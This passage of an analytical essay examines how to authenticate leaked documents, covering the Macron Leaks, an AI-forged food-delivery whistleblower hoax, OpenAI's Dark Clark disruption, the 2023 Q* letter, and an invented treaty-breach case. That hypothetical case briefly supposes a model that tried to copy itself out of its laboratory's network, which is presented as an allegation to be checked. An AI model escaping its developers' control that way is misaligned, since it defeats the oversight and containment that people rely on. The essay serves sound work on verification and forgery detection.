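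The decoys also helped the campaign mislead the public. One of Macron's colleagues later admitted that obvious fakes had allowed the team to "pass off real emails as fakes". The colleague's example was an authentic message in which a manager wrote of laying off as many employees as possible after 5 May. This is a case of the liar's dividend, though the embarrassment avoided was fairly minor. The campaign's statement on the night of the leak blamed the fake documents on the people circulating the files and did not mention that the campaign had made some itself.

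As emptywheel points out, the decoys may also weaken the case against Russia. If the campaign forged some files, a clumsy error that looks like the work of Russian hackers may be the campaign's own. Some people even claimed that the campaign had forged and leaked the entire archive to make itself look honest. The signed emails disprove that theory, but the campaign's admission that it had made fakes gave people a reason to take it seriously.

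An AI company that planted decoys would take a greater risk than Macron's team did. The team could use jokes because it only needed to waste time. A company trying to fool a foreign intelligence service would need believable files, such as an invented training log, and the service might conclude from the log that the company had crossed an AI red line. The company would then have to prove that it had forged the log, which would be very hard unless it had given someone else a record of the decoy before the theft.

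### The electoral commission, the press and WikiLeaks

French law bars candidates from making public statements or giving interviews from midnight on the Friday before a Sunday vote until the last polls close, 44 hours later. The newest stolen emails were 11 days old, so the hackers could have published earlier. Waiting until Friday evening left the campaign a few hours to answer, but it also left the hackers little time to persuade anyone.

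Macron's team alerted the broadcasting regulator at 10 pm. By 11:30 pm the regulator had asked television and radio stations not to broadcast election news taken from online platforms. On Saturday the electoral commission, a temporary body that supervises presidential campaigns, asked all media not to report the contents of the files. It warned that reporting them could be a criminal offence, according to IBTimes UK's *French media warned reporting on Macron Leaks hacked emails* (2017) and DW's *Officials warn media not to quote #MacronLeaks* (2017). The commission relied on the theft, the likelihood of some forgery and the nearness of the vote, so it did not need to know which files were false or who had stolen them.

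Most traditional French media complied. Le Monde told its readers about the leak but said it would publish any revelations only after investigating them. It objected to the timing because the people involved could not legally reply, according to iMediaEthics' *Why Le Monde Won't Publish Macron Leaks until after May 7*. After the election, French journalists went through the files, found nothing illegal, and described how the campaign had raised almost €13 million in record time.

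This restraint looks wise partly because the files were dull. Some of Le Pen's aides saw the commission's warning as an attempt to suppress a scandal, and if the archive had contained a real one, voters would have learned of it too late. An adjudicator in an AI case could usually postpone a ruling while experts examined a leak, whereas an electoral commission cannot postpone a vote. But a leaker could time a release for just before a treaty signing or a vote on sanctions, and governments would then face a similar choice.

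WikiLeaks did more than any other account to spread the story, even as it expressed doubts. It linked to the files in May but hosted them only in July, after checking the signatures. Macron's party accused it of resuming the "destabilization operation". Still, WikiLeaks had separated the emails it could verify from those it could not, which neither the hackers nor the campaign had done.

### Eight years to a French accusation

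About ten days before the leak, Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, had attributed the phishing to APT28, the hacking group suspected in the Satter case. Guillaume Poupard, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, replied that the methods were very similar to APT28's but that a highly competent group might be imitating them. According to Reuters (2017), the American company Flashpoint said on the night of the release that APT28 might also be responsible for the leak, but the evidence was not conclusive. The Kremlin had already denied attacking the campaign. Thomas Rid, an academic expert on cyberattacks, put the probability of a Russian operation at about 60 per cent.

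American intelligence was more certain. Four days after the leak, the director of the National Security Agency, Michael Rogers, told Congress that the United States had watched Russians penetrate French systems and had warned France. Yet on 1 June Poupard said the attack was so simple that almost anyone could have done it, and that he had no evidence of whether APT28 was responsible. Both men may have been right, because Rogers did not say that the penetrated systems belonged to Macron's campaign, and Poupard was describing what his agency found when it investigated the leak.

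The United States acted first, when a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 in October 2020, according to the Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The Associated Press' *Six Russian Military Officers Charged In Vast Hacking Campaign* reported that the charges covered a hack-and-leak operation against Macron's party in the days before the election.

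France formally named the GRU on 29 April 2025, almost eight years after the leak. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) says the GRU used APT28 in "attempts to destabilize the French elections in 2017". The statement does not mention the leaked files, but the Kyiv Independent's *France accuses Russia of escalating cyberattacks since 2021* said the ministry had also blamed APT28 for the attack in which Macron's emails came out mixed with disinformation.

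These accusations agree on the GRU but not on the details. The conference list placed Roshka in Unit 26165, the American indictment charged officers of Unit 74455, and France named a hacking group. Several units may have worked on the same operation, with one stealing the files and another releasing them. The evidence makes GRU involvement in the hack very likely. It is weaker on who posted the files on 4chan, and it does not establish whether any particular email is false.

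The delay probably had technical and political causes. Poupard said in 2017 that he lacked evidence, and Tait thought the technical case was much weaker than the one against Russia over the theft of US Democratic Party emails in 2016. But Untersinger had already observed of the US case that governments take months to accuse Russia mainly because of the diplomatic consequences. France had customarily avoided naming the states behind cyberattacks, and its 2025 statement was the first of its kind, according to the Washington Examiner's *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks and election interference*. By then France had much less of a relationship with Russia to protect, because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An adjudicator that waited for an official attribution before examining a leak could wait years, whereas Graham was checking signatures within hours.

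### Why the leak made so little difference

Macron won with 66.1 per cent of the vote, about 32 points ahead of Le Pen. Polls during the campaign had put his lead at 20 to 25 points, so there is no sign that the leak cost him support. But with a lead that large, even a damaging leak might not have changed the result. Jeangène Vilmer, who draws 15 lessons from the French response, accepts that Macron would probably have won even with weaker defences.

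The other strong explanation is that the files were dull. François Fillon had been the early favourite until newspapers reported that his wife had received public money for little or no work, which ruined his chances. French voters were clearly willing to punish a candidate over a scandal, but the Macron archive did not contain one. Because the archive held so little, ECFR's analysis suggested, only as a theory, that someone might have staged the release to incriminate Russia. Graham's simpler explanation was that the hackers had probably targeted everyone in the campaign, got into a few accounts and published what they had rather than waste it.

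Other explanations probably matter less. The leak probably came too late to shift the election, as WikiLeaks said at the time. It also spread mainly in English. Of the 1,654 accounts most involved in circulating it, 76 per cent were not French, and French nationalists tend to dislike American influence and English slogans. The press showed restraint and kept the files out of the main news for two days, but they contained little to report. Jeangène Vilmer also credits a French tradition of rational scepticism, but this is hard to test.

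The precautions the campaign took before the theft may have helped it most. Its staff assumed that someone would eventually read their email, so they used it for routine matters, discussed confidential ones on encrypted apps and kept the most sensitive for face-to-face meetings. This partly explains why the hackers found so little. An AI company that did the same would have less to lose in a leak, but it would also have fewer records for disproving a forgery, and inspectors would find it harder to tell whether the company had kept its promises.

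## Leaks made with AI in 2026: a false whistleblower and a Russian operation

The person who forged the Niger letters had real government stationery, and CyberBerkut had David Satter's stolen report. The anonymous Reddit user who contacted a journalist in January 2026 had no inside material that anyone has found. He sent an employee badge and an 18-page internal paper, both apparently made with AI, and his story collapsed within days. In October OpenAI reported that a group in Russia had used ChatGPT to help produce fake leaks in Latin America. The group also used paid staff and forged emails, and one of its hoaxes reportedly went unnoticed for two months.

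### A delivery engineer on Reddit

The Reddit account, Trowaway_whistleblow, was new. Its owner claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a food-delivery company, which he did not name. He wrote that the company slowed down ordinary deliveries to make priority orders look faster, and that it charged a "regulatory response fee" to pay for lobbying against drivers' unions. His most shocking claim was that the app gave a high "desperation score" to drivers who logged on late in the evening and instantly accepted every badly paid order, and then stopped offering them better-paid work.

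The post received 86,000 upvotes and reached Reddit's front page, and a screenshot of it on X got more than 36 million views. Casey Newton tells the story in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, published in Platformer, his newsletter about technology platforms. He thought the post credible partly because companies in this business had behaved badly before. DoorDash had taken drivers' tips, and Uber had used a secret tool called Greyball to hide from regulators. The hoaxer had built his story around real events like these. Newton was also about to return from holiday and wanted a scoop for the new year.

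### What first convinced the reporter

Newton contacted the user on a Saturday and shared his contact details for Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The user wrote back nine minutes later. He wanted to stay anonymous, as most genuine leakers do, and complained that other news organisations had asked for too much personal information. When Newton asked for proof of identity, the user offered a photo of his employee badge with the name blurred. The badge looked plausible and appeared to be from Uber Eats, which his complaint had not previously named.

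The paper, "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling", arrived on Sunday. It was dated 14 October 2024, marked "Confidential" on every page, and supposedly written by a behavioural economics team at Uber. Most of it described the design of the system behind the desperation score, with charts, diagrams and formulas.

Newton admits that the paper fooled him at first. It resembled many AI papers he had read and, he says, perhaps half understood. He had been wary of forgeries since 2004, when the American television programme *60 Minutes* used forged documents in a report on George W. Bush's military service, but he did not know enough about the subject to see that the paper was nonsense.

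By its end, the paper had supported every other claim in the Reddit post, including several unrelated to the score. Although it was a technical description of software, it included a long section on evading regulators. It also proposed using Apple Watch data to find distressed drivers who might accept lower pay, and listening through their phones for crying or arguments. Newton was hoping the story was true, and he took the paper for conclusive evidence.

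The paper's completeness should have made it less convincing. Employees usually write internal papers about one problem, for colleagues who already know the background. If a single paper confirms everything on an accuser's list, the simplest explanation is that somebody wrote it from that list.

### How the hoax came apart

The source tried to hurry Newton by saying that other reporters also had the paper and asking when Newton would publish. When Newton asked him for a current or former colleague who could help explain it, the source replied, "Not really."

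This refusal was weak evidence, since a real engineer might also want to protect colleagues. But it added to Newton's doubts, and he began to wonder about the badge. He uploaded the picture of it to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which can detect the hidden watermark that Google's AI tools put in their images. According to its reply, Google's AI had generated or edited "most or all" of the picture.

Gemini's answer justified much more suspicion but was not conclusive. The source had offered to blur his name, and if he had done that with one of Google's AI tools, a photo of a real badge might have produced the same answer. The check also relied partly on luck, because it looks for Google's own watermark and a badge made with another company's image generator might have passed.

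Newton then asked the source for his name and a LinkedIn profile. The source wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his Signal account a few hours later. A frightened employee might have done the same, but one with a real badge could first have explained how he had edited the photo.

The original post was in good English, but the source made frequent mistakes in his messages to Newton, and Reddit users noticed the same contrast in his replies to comments. This suggests he had help with the post, perhaps from AI. It doesn't show he invented the story, because a real engineer with poor English might ask a chatbot to tidy up a complaint. Another sceptic asked whether any software engineer would use a library's wifi to avoid detection.

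The best evidence against the paper came from a former engineer at a ride-sharing company whom Newton already knew. The engineer pointed out various mistakes and said that companies in this business run experiments and describe the results in narrow papers, and that they do not write down plans to exploit workers and evade the law. His judgement did not depend on the badge, the source's behaviour or a detection tool. His last point is the weakest, because companies do sometimes put incriminating things in writing. An adjudicator who assumed otherwise would reject some of the most important genuine leaks.

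Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied that the post was about them or that they did what it described. A guilty company would have issued the same denial, so the denials are weak evidence. Exposing the badge and the paper as fakes removed the only support for the accusation, but it could not prove that no delivery company scores its drivers this way.

Newton does not identify the hoaxer. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told him it was probably a prank. Mantzarlis added that Russian influence operations also try to waste journalists' time with false leads, so a reporter who receives such a file may be unable to tell whether it came from a bored individual or a government.

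### The front organisation in Operation Dark Clark

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had broken up a Russian operation and an Iranian one. It named the Russian one Dark Clark, after an invented person called Mia Clark. The operators appeared to be in Russia and mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the operators used VPNs to hide their location.

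The operators seem to have controlled the Social Research Center through "Clark". The centre presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India, an unlikely subject for Russian propaganda that may have made it look harmless. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though some of its work seemed intended to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

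Lautman (2026) explains in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre's researchers were real people whom the operators hired, paid and directed. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original research, and believes that the staff did not know they were working for Russians. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) that OpenAI called the centre the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years.

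In August 2026 OpenAI had exposed another Russian operation, which promoted a supposed think tank in Israel called the International Burke Institute. This front was cheaper and easier to check. Lautman writes that the institute published copied research and put researchers' names on articles they had not written. The Council on Foreign Relations' *the influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that it also claimed the UN children's agency, UNICEF, as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Anyone could test such claims by asking the people and organisations concerned. The same check at the Social Research Center would have reached employees who could honestly confirm that they had done the research but did not know who was paying for it.

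### Fake leaks and forged instructions

The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of this material circulated online, and that some of the false stories spread enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. The denials show that the claims reached officials, but they don't show that many people believed them. The denials may even have helped the operators by repeating the claims to people who had not heard them.

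The operation's best-documented hoax took place in May 2026, when the operators used a fake email address to pose as the education authority for Peru's Lima region and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a movement for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire him, but many Poles hate him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

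A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school had held such an event. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish report then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The operators told their superiors that several schools had obeyed and sent back photographs.

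The email was forged, but the school event happened. A journalist who called the school would have found teachers and pupils who remembered it, and could then have written a false story about Ukraine spreading extremism in Latin America. To find the deception, someone had to ask why the school had held the event and then check the instruction with the education authority.

That took about two months, according to BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, a second-hand account from a Ukrainian news site. The hoax came to light after Ukraine's embassy made an official enquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. The site also describes a similar trick in Ecuador, where some schools held ceremonies swearing loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, former head of the American military contractor Blackwater. The education minister condemned the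 ceremonies.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI discovered much of this because the operators used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, which was their main use of it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to make campaign material. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had used AI as a shortcut, which helped get them caught.

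The reports came from people inside the operation who did not expect outsiders to read them, which normally makes a document persuasive. But in these reports the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. According to BlackSeaNews, they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could pass off as their own work. OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

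If someone had leaked these reports to a court, experts could have authenticated them, and the court might still have blamed the operators for things they never did. Employees at an AI company also have reasons to impress their managers, so a genuine internal memo could exaggerate the progress of a forbidden project or describe a failed experiment as a success.

OpenAI therefore looked for confirmation outside the reports. It found the Peruvian and Polish articles and the politician's reaction, and rated the operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far influence campaigns spread. No operation it had previously disrupted had reached that level. NPR attributes the assessment to the public response from a political figure, so the rating is fairly well founded for the Peruvian hoax but provides little evidence of how well the fake leaks worked.

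OpenAI could see only what the operators did on its own services, so its records would not include any forgeries they made by hand or with another company's AI. Its finding that fakes were a minority of the workload may therefore be true of the operators' use of ChatGPT but not of the operation as a whole.

OpenAI was also cautious about who was responsible, reporting only possible links to Politology, also called La Compania, a network that grew out of the influence operations of the late Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. The operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology. They had also claimed credit for some of its suspected work, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. This second clue is weak, because people who take credit for others' work are unreliable sources about who they are.

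Lautman describes two other investigations that could be relevant. In February 2026 the journalism network Forbidden Stories and its partners reported, from leaked internal documents, that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken over Politology. In July another group of researchers found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, but they did not connect those subscriptions to Dark Clark. An accusation against the SVR would therefore depend on an uncertain link between Dark Clark and Politology, and on another set of leaked documents.

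OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both operations. But a month later BlackSeaNews, citing a website that had cited another website, stated that OpenAI's researchers had found Politology responsible.

Evidence of this kind would be awkward in an AI breach dispute. If a leaked memo accused OpenAI of breaching an AI red line, and OpenAI announced that a foreign group had written the memo with ChatGPT, the proof would be in the accused company's own chat records. If the group had used a competitor's chatbot, the competitor would have the records and might not want to help. A forger who ran a freely downloadable model on a private computer would leave no records with any AI company.

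### The two cases compared

The hoaxer and the Russian operators both used AI to make false inside evidence, but they spent very different amounts of money and effort.

| | Delivery-app hoax | Dark Clark |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Probably very low: an anonymous account and AI tools that work in minutes | Salaries for researchers, and staff to run the operation |
| Skill | Enough to impress a reporter but not an engineer | Running a front organisation, impersonating officials and getting stories into the press |
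| Goal | Unknown, perhaps a prank | Damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in Latin America |
| Known reach | More than 36 million views of one screenshot | News reports in several countries, official denials and a politician's response |
| Detection | A reporter's questions, a watermark and an engineer | An embassy's enquiry in Peru, and OpenAI's examination of its accounts |

The reach figures are not comparable. The screenshot probably reached far more people than the story about the Peruvian school, but the Russian operators got schools to act and a politician to respond. In a breach dispute, persuading one trusted official could matter more than reaching millions of social media users.

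The hoaxer also made himself easy to question by exchanging messages with a reporter for half an hour. He promised more evidence and then had to supply it. The operators dealt with the public through employees who did not know the secret and so could not reveal it. But a larger operation leaves more traces, including salary payments, emails to schools and reports to superiors, while the hoaxer could delete one account and disappear.

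### What AI changed

OpenAI was most struck by how much the two operations it exposed in October resembled complex influence campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Michigan Public (2024) reported a similar view from Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, about a set of earlier operations. He said AI could produce more content and better translations but did not solve the main problem of getting the content to people in a way that seemed credible. OpenAI sells AI, so it has an interest in playing down AI's part in propaganda. Still, the Peruvian case supports Nimmo, since its success depended on schools trusting what looked like an official email.

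The Iranian operation suggests that better writing can also help credibility. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. Linvill told NPR that the language seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more to achieve this a few years earlier. The Niger letters had misspelled words and wrong titles. Spelling mistakes will expose fewer forgers now, and the Reddit hoaxer made his in messages he typed himself.

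The apparent effort behind a document no longer indicates that it is authentic. Newton writes in Platformer that for most of his career he would have thought the Uber paper highly credible because of how long it would have taken to write. Few people would have spent weeks inventing 18 pages of technical detail to fool a reporter. Now someone can generate such a paper in minutes and a badge in seconds.

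As a rough illustration, suppose that one genuine leaker in five can supply a long technical paper, and that before AI only one hoaxer in 100 would bother to write one. Receiving such a paper then multiplies the odds that the source is genuine by 20, which raises a reporter's estimate from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. If AI lets one hoaxer in five supply a paper, the estimate stays at 10 per cent. If half of all hoaxers supply one, it falls to about 4 per cent, because hoaxers are then more likely than genuine leakers to send a long paper.

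Technical detail still has some value, but only to a reader who can check it. The engineer found mistakes that Newton had missed. In a dispute over an AI training run, few people could tell whether a log was forged, and many of them would work for the accused company or its competitors. Newton also expects fakes to improve as AI does, so even experts may find fewer mistakes in future ones.

Checking a leak is also slow. A forger can make a paper in minutes, but Newton spent parts of two days checking one source and needed a specialist's help. Mantzarlis warned that fabricators can now produce far more evidence that is credible enough to need review than was possible before. If an inspectorate needed two working days for each plausible leak, 100 forgeries would occupy one inspector for most of a year. Even if the inspector rejected every one, genuine leaks would have to wait.

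Human contacts are harder to fabricate than documents. A real employee has a work history, with managers and former colleagues who remember them. The hoaxer could make a badge in seconds but could not refer Newton to anyone who had worked with him.

Dark Clark shows how an operation with money can get around this by hiring researchers instead of inventing them. Contacts can also be impostors. *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (Biddle, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Russian pranksters convinced senior national security officials at OpenAI that they were talking to a Ukrainian official. The OpenAI officials told the pranksters that they wanted to expand the company's offensive military AI.

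A check is therefore more reliable when the source of the leak doesn't choose the contact. A "colleague" supplied by the hoaxer might have been an accomplice. The engineer who read the paper was more reliable because Newton already knew him and the hoaxer hadn't chosen him. In Peru, the education authority could have exposed the forged email if a school had called the authority on a number the school already had, instead of replying to the sender.

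These checks are hardest on genuine whistleblowers who act alone. An engineer who found evidence of a breach might be too afraid of being reported to tell a colleague or give a name. A detailed internal document used to partly make up for that secrecy, but since the delivery-app hoax, reporters have good reason to think a stranger could have produced it over a weekend.

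## The 2023 Q* letter and how a rival state could fake an AI breach

On 23 November 2023 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a picture of a partly blacked-out letter that seemed to come from inside OpenAI. Its author wrote that one of the company's AI systems had broken AES-192, a version of the encryption standard that protects data worldwide. Less than a week earlier OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who had since returned. Nobody outside the company knew quite why he had been fired, and readers could see the claim in the letter as a dramatic explanation.

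The letter was very probably a hoax, though nobody has proved this or found its author. It describes a secret AI system that reads encrypted messages. One state might accuse another of building such a system, so the letter gives some idea of how a fake breach allegation could start.

### Two letters that people confused

The day before the 4chan post, Reuters had reported on a different letter. Two unnamed people told Reuters that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board, before it fired Altman, about an AI discovery they said could threaten humanity. One of the two said a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star", could solve mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren. The Reuters story, which appeared in New Zealand as RNZ's *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), does not mention encryption. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not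 check what Q* could do, and the staff who had supposedly written the letter did not respond.

It is unclear whether the board received the letter. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that a source had told The Verge, an American technology site, that the board never received one. Both accounts of the letter rely on anonymous sources, and both could be true if the researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors.

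Other outlets soon reported the story with more certainty than Reuters had. A Reuters source had said that an OpenAI executive, Mira Murati, acknowledged Q* and a letter in a message to staff. OpenAI's spokesperson said she had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023), published in Fortune, repeated the source's version but left out the spokesperson's. It also described the letter as sent by the board, not to it. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* wrongly attributed to Reuters a claim that Murati had told staff the letter led to Altman's dismissal.

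The 4chan letter had the reference "Q-451-921", so readers who had heard of an unpublished letter about Q* could easily think the picture showed that letter, or something from the same files. News of an unpublished document helps a forger, because people already believe the document exists and have nothing to compare a fake with.

The post appeared about eight hours after The Information, a technology news site, first named Q*. Someone who knows the field could easily have written the short letter in that time, although its defenders argued that nobody could have produced such a convincing fake so quickly.

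### Words from a real NSA newsletter

The 4chan letter described a system called QUALIA that could judge its own performance and had suggested changes to its own design. The system had supposedly decrypted an AES-192 message without being given the key or trying every possible one, using a method its makers did not fully understand. AES-192 has about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible keys, and a computer testing a trillion trillion of them every second would need roughly 2 × 10²⁶ years to try them all.

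The letter also contained two obscure terms, Project Tundra and Tau analysis, which some readers took as signs of inside knowledge. Both terms come from NSA's *The EDGE* (2008), a real newsletter from a research laboratory at the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service. It describes a 12-week summer programme in which 22 mathematics undergraduates worked with the agency's mathematicians. One team, on a project called TUNDRA, investigated whether "a potentially new technique", the Tau statistic, was useful for analysing electronic codebooks, a class of ciphers that includes AES. The passage does not mention AES-192 or report that anyone broke a cipher.

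The German magazine Der Spiegel published a large set of NSA documents, including this newsletter, on 28 December 2014, and Schneier (2014) blogged about them the same day in *New Documents on NSA's Cryptanalysis Capabilities*. Robert Graham, who later checked the signatures in the Macron Leaks, also wrote that day that the magazine had made far too much of TUNDRA. His post for Errata Security, *That Spiegel NSA story is activist nonsense* (2014), explained that the NSA gives codenames to nearly everything and classifies even unimportant work as highly as it can, so a codename and a "top secret" label do not show that a project mattered. Graham was a little too dismissive in treating the programme mainly as a way to find recruits, since the newsletter says the students worked on "classified, operational problems". But even if the NSA found the Tau statistic useful in 2008, that would not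 be evidence of what OpenAI's software did in 2023.

The reference had been public for almost nine years, and anyone researching the NSA's attempts to attack AES could have come across it. Defenders of the letter thought it was too obscure for a prankster to have found, but it shows only that the author did some reading. Showing access to OpenAI would have required a detail that was secret when the post appeared and was later confirmed, and no such detail has come to light.

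WinBuzzer's _Is OpenAI's Q* AI Model a Threat to Humanity?_ advised readers to take the letter "with a truckload of salt" but left open the possibility that it was real, partly because Meta's Llama model had leaked on 4chan before its launch. The comparison is weak because people who downloaded Llama could run it and see that it worked, but they can't test a picture of a letter. WinBuzzer also mistook Project Tundra for the name of an OpenAI research project, which removed the best clue to the term's origin, much as the Italian summaries of the Niger letters left out the stamps and letterheads.

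The strongest reason to disbelieve the letter is its central claim, that an AI system had broken AES-192. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had improved an attack on AES, but only on a weakened version with seven rounds of scrambling. The full cipher has 10, 12 or 14, depending on the length of the key. Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that even this attack needs 2⁸⁹ operations and requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, neither of which is remotely practical. Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) suggests that Mythos's failure to find a stronger attack may be more significant than the improvement. If a far more capable model had got only this far by the summer of 2026, a system in 2023 is very unlikely to have broken the full AES-192 cipher.

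### How people read Altman's answer

On 29 November The Verge asked Altman about the reports of a Q* breakthrough. He replied "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak" and then spoke generally about rapid progress and safety. The technology news site BGR quoted the full reply in _Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?_ and said the word "leak" seemed to indicate that the concerns in the staff letter were real. The Decoder's _OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comments on the no longer secret Q* project_ called the reply an indirect confirmation, because Altman could easily have dismissed a made-up story.

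Altman probably did confirm that something called Q* existed, since people do not usually call pure invention a leak. Turing Church's *The OpenAI drama* (2023), a newsletter that reproduced the 4chan letter, noted that it was not entirely clear whether he meant that letter. He probably did not, because the question was about press reports, and those concerned school mathematics. He said nothing about encryption.

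The Decoder's argument also assumes that a chief executive will deny any false story. Many companies don't, with good reason. If OpenAI denied every false leak and stayed silent about every true one, its silence would confirm the leak. A company that wants to keep secrets therefore has to decline to comment on some false stories too. How much a refusal to comment reveals depends on the company's usual practice, and an adjudicator would learn more by showing the company a particular document and asking whether its staff wrote it.

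### A leak that the company confirmed

In 2025 Reuters did much the same with Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. It obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", and sent the company questions before publishing *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025). Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, according to Global News, a Canadian outlet that carried the story. Meta also said that after receiving the questions it had removed passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children.

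This is very good evidence of authenticity, because Meta had an obvious interest in disowning the rules if it plausibly could. The document also gave reporters people to ask, unlike the 4chan letter, which named no one they could call. According to the document's text, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it, and each of those departments could have contradicted a forgery.

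US Senator Edward Markey later asked Meta to send him the rules (Markey, 2025, *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*). If Meta complied, he would have a copy that had not passed through a leaker or a newsroom.

Even so, the rules show only what Meta told its staff to accept. Finding out how often chatbots flirted with children would require records of conversations. An AI laboratory accused of breaching a treaty would also have more to lose than Meta did. If admitting that a memo is real could lead to sanctions, an adjudicator cannot count on the laboratory to admit it.

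### An invented breach case

The following case is imaginary, and what it shows is a matter of reasoning, since no state is known to have done this.

In a hypothetical case, two rival states have agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without first telling a group of inspectors. One state then accuses the other's leading laboratory of secretly training such a model over 60 days in the spring. It also claims that the finished model tried to copy itself out of the laboratory's network. The accuser supplies four documents and a witness.

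| Evidence | What a forger would have to get right | Records that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report | Which tests existed at the time, how they are scored and who signs such reports | The test makers' release dates and outside testers' own results |
| Staff messages | Who worked together, what they already knew and where they were that day | The messaging provider's servers, colleagues' phones, leave and travel records |
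| Training log | Times, hardware and quantities of computing that fit together | Electricity meters, chip sales and the data centre's maintenance records |
| Transcript of the model misbehaving | Very little apart from a believable style | The model itself and the logs of any outside system it supposedly reached |
| Insider | A career that other people remember, and answers to unexpected questions | Tax and payroll records, and former colleagues whom the accuser did not choose |

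The most useful records belong to people with no stake in the dispute. The laboratory could change its own payroll and maintenance files, but it can't easily change the records on a foreign messaging company's servers or the date a university released a test.

An evaluation report describes how well a model did on a set of tests, such as tasks that measure whether it can carry out a cyberattack. A report dated March that includes a test from June is anachronistic, like Qatar's nineteenth-century letters with seals from the 1980s. A report can also contain impossible scores. If a test has 40 tasks and the model tries each once, every task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the model can't score 63 per cent. Partial credit or an average over several attempts could innocently explain such a score, so before drawing a conclusion the adjudicator should ask for the individual results, which a forger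 would also have to invent.

Staff messages are easy to forge, but it is hard to make them consistent with the way a real office works. A message that explains the whole secret project in clear sentences should arouse suspicion, as the delivery-app paper should have done. Even authentic messages may mislead, because engineers joke and discuss training runs they never start. The best way to check a message is to question the other people in the conversation, if investigators can do so separately and without their managers present.

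A training log has more quantities that must agree with one another. Suppose a log shows a run of 10²⁷ calculations over sixty days, on chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the run would need some 480,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw nearly 700 megawatts. If the electricity company's meters recorded only 70 megawatts at the site, either the log is false or most of the computing took place elsewhere, and the accuser would have to say where. Matching figures would prove much less, because permitted runs could have used the same amount of power.

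A forger could avoid most of these problems by changing a few lines in the stolen log of a permitted run, much as someone altered David Satter's report. The case might then depend on whether the laboratory had given someone else a fingerprint of its logs before the dispute.

The insider may be the most persuasive evidence, because people can question a witness. The delivery-app hoaxer gave up when Platformer's reporter asked for a name, but an intelligence service could recruit and coach someone who really had worked at the laboratory. Payroll records would confirm the job, and former colleagues would remember the witness. None of this would show that the witness saw the forbidden run. The adjudicator would need to know which projects the person had access to and when they left. Even a sincere engineer who saw part of a large training job might wrongly believe that it exceeded the limit.

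Adding evidence helps a forger persuade people but gives investigators more to check. Suppose each of the five items, if forged, has a 20 per cent chance of containing a mistake that outside records would reveal. If the mistakes are independent, investigators who can see all five items and the records have a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. A careful accuser might therefore publish one document and withhold the others, saying this protects sources. Agreement among the five items would be weak evidence that they are genuine if one office had made them all.

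### Why a transcript proves so little

A chatbot transcript is a text file, so anyone can type one, including the model's half of the conversation. Earlier forgers needed letterheads, seals or old paper, but someone inventing a transcript needs only to know how chatbots write, and can get a real chatbot to supply the words.

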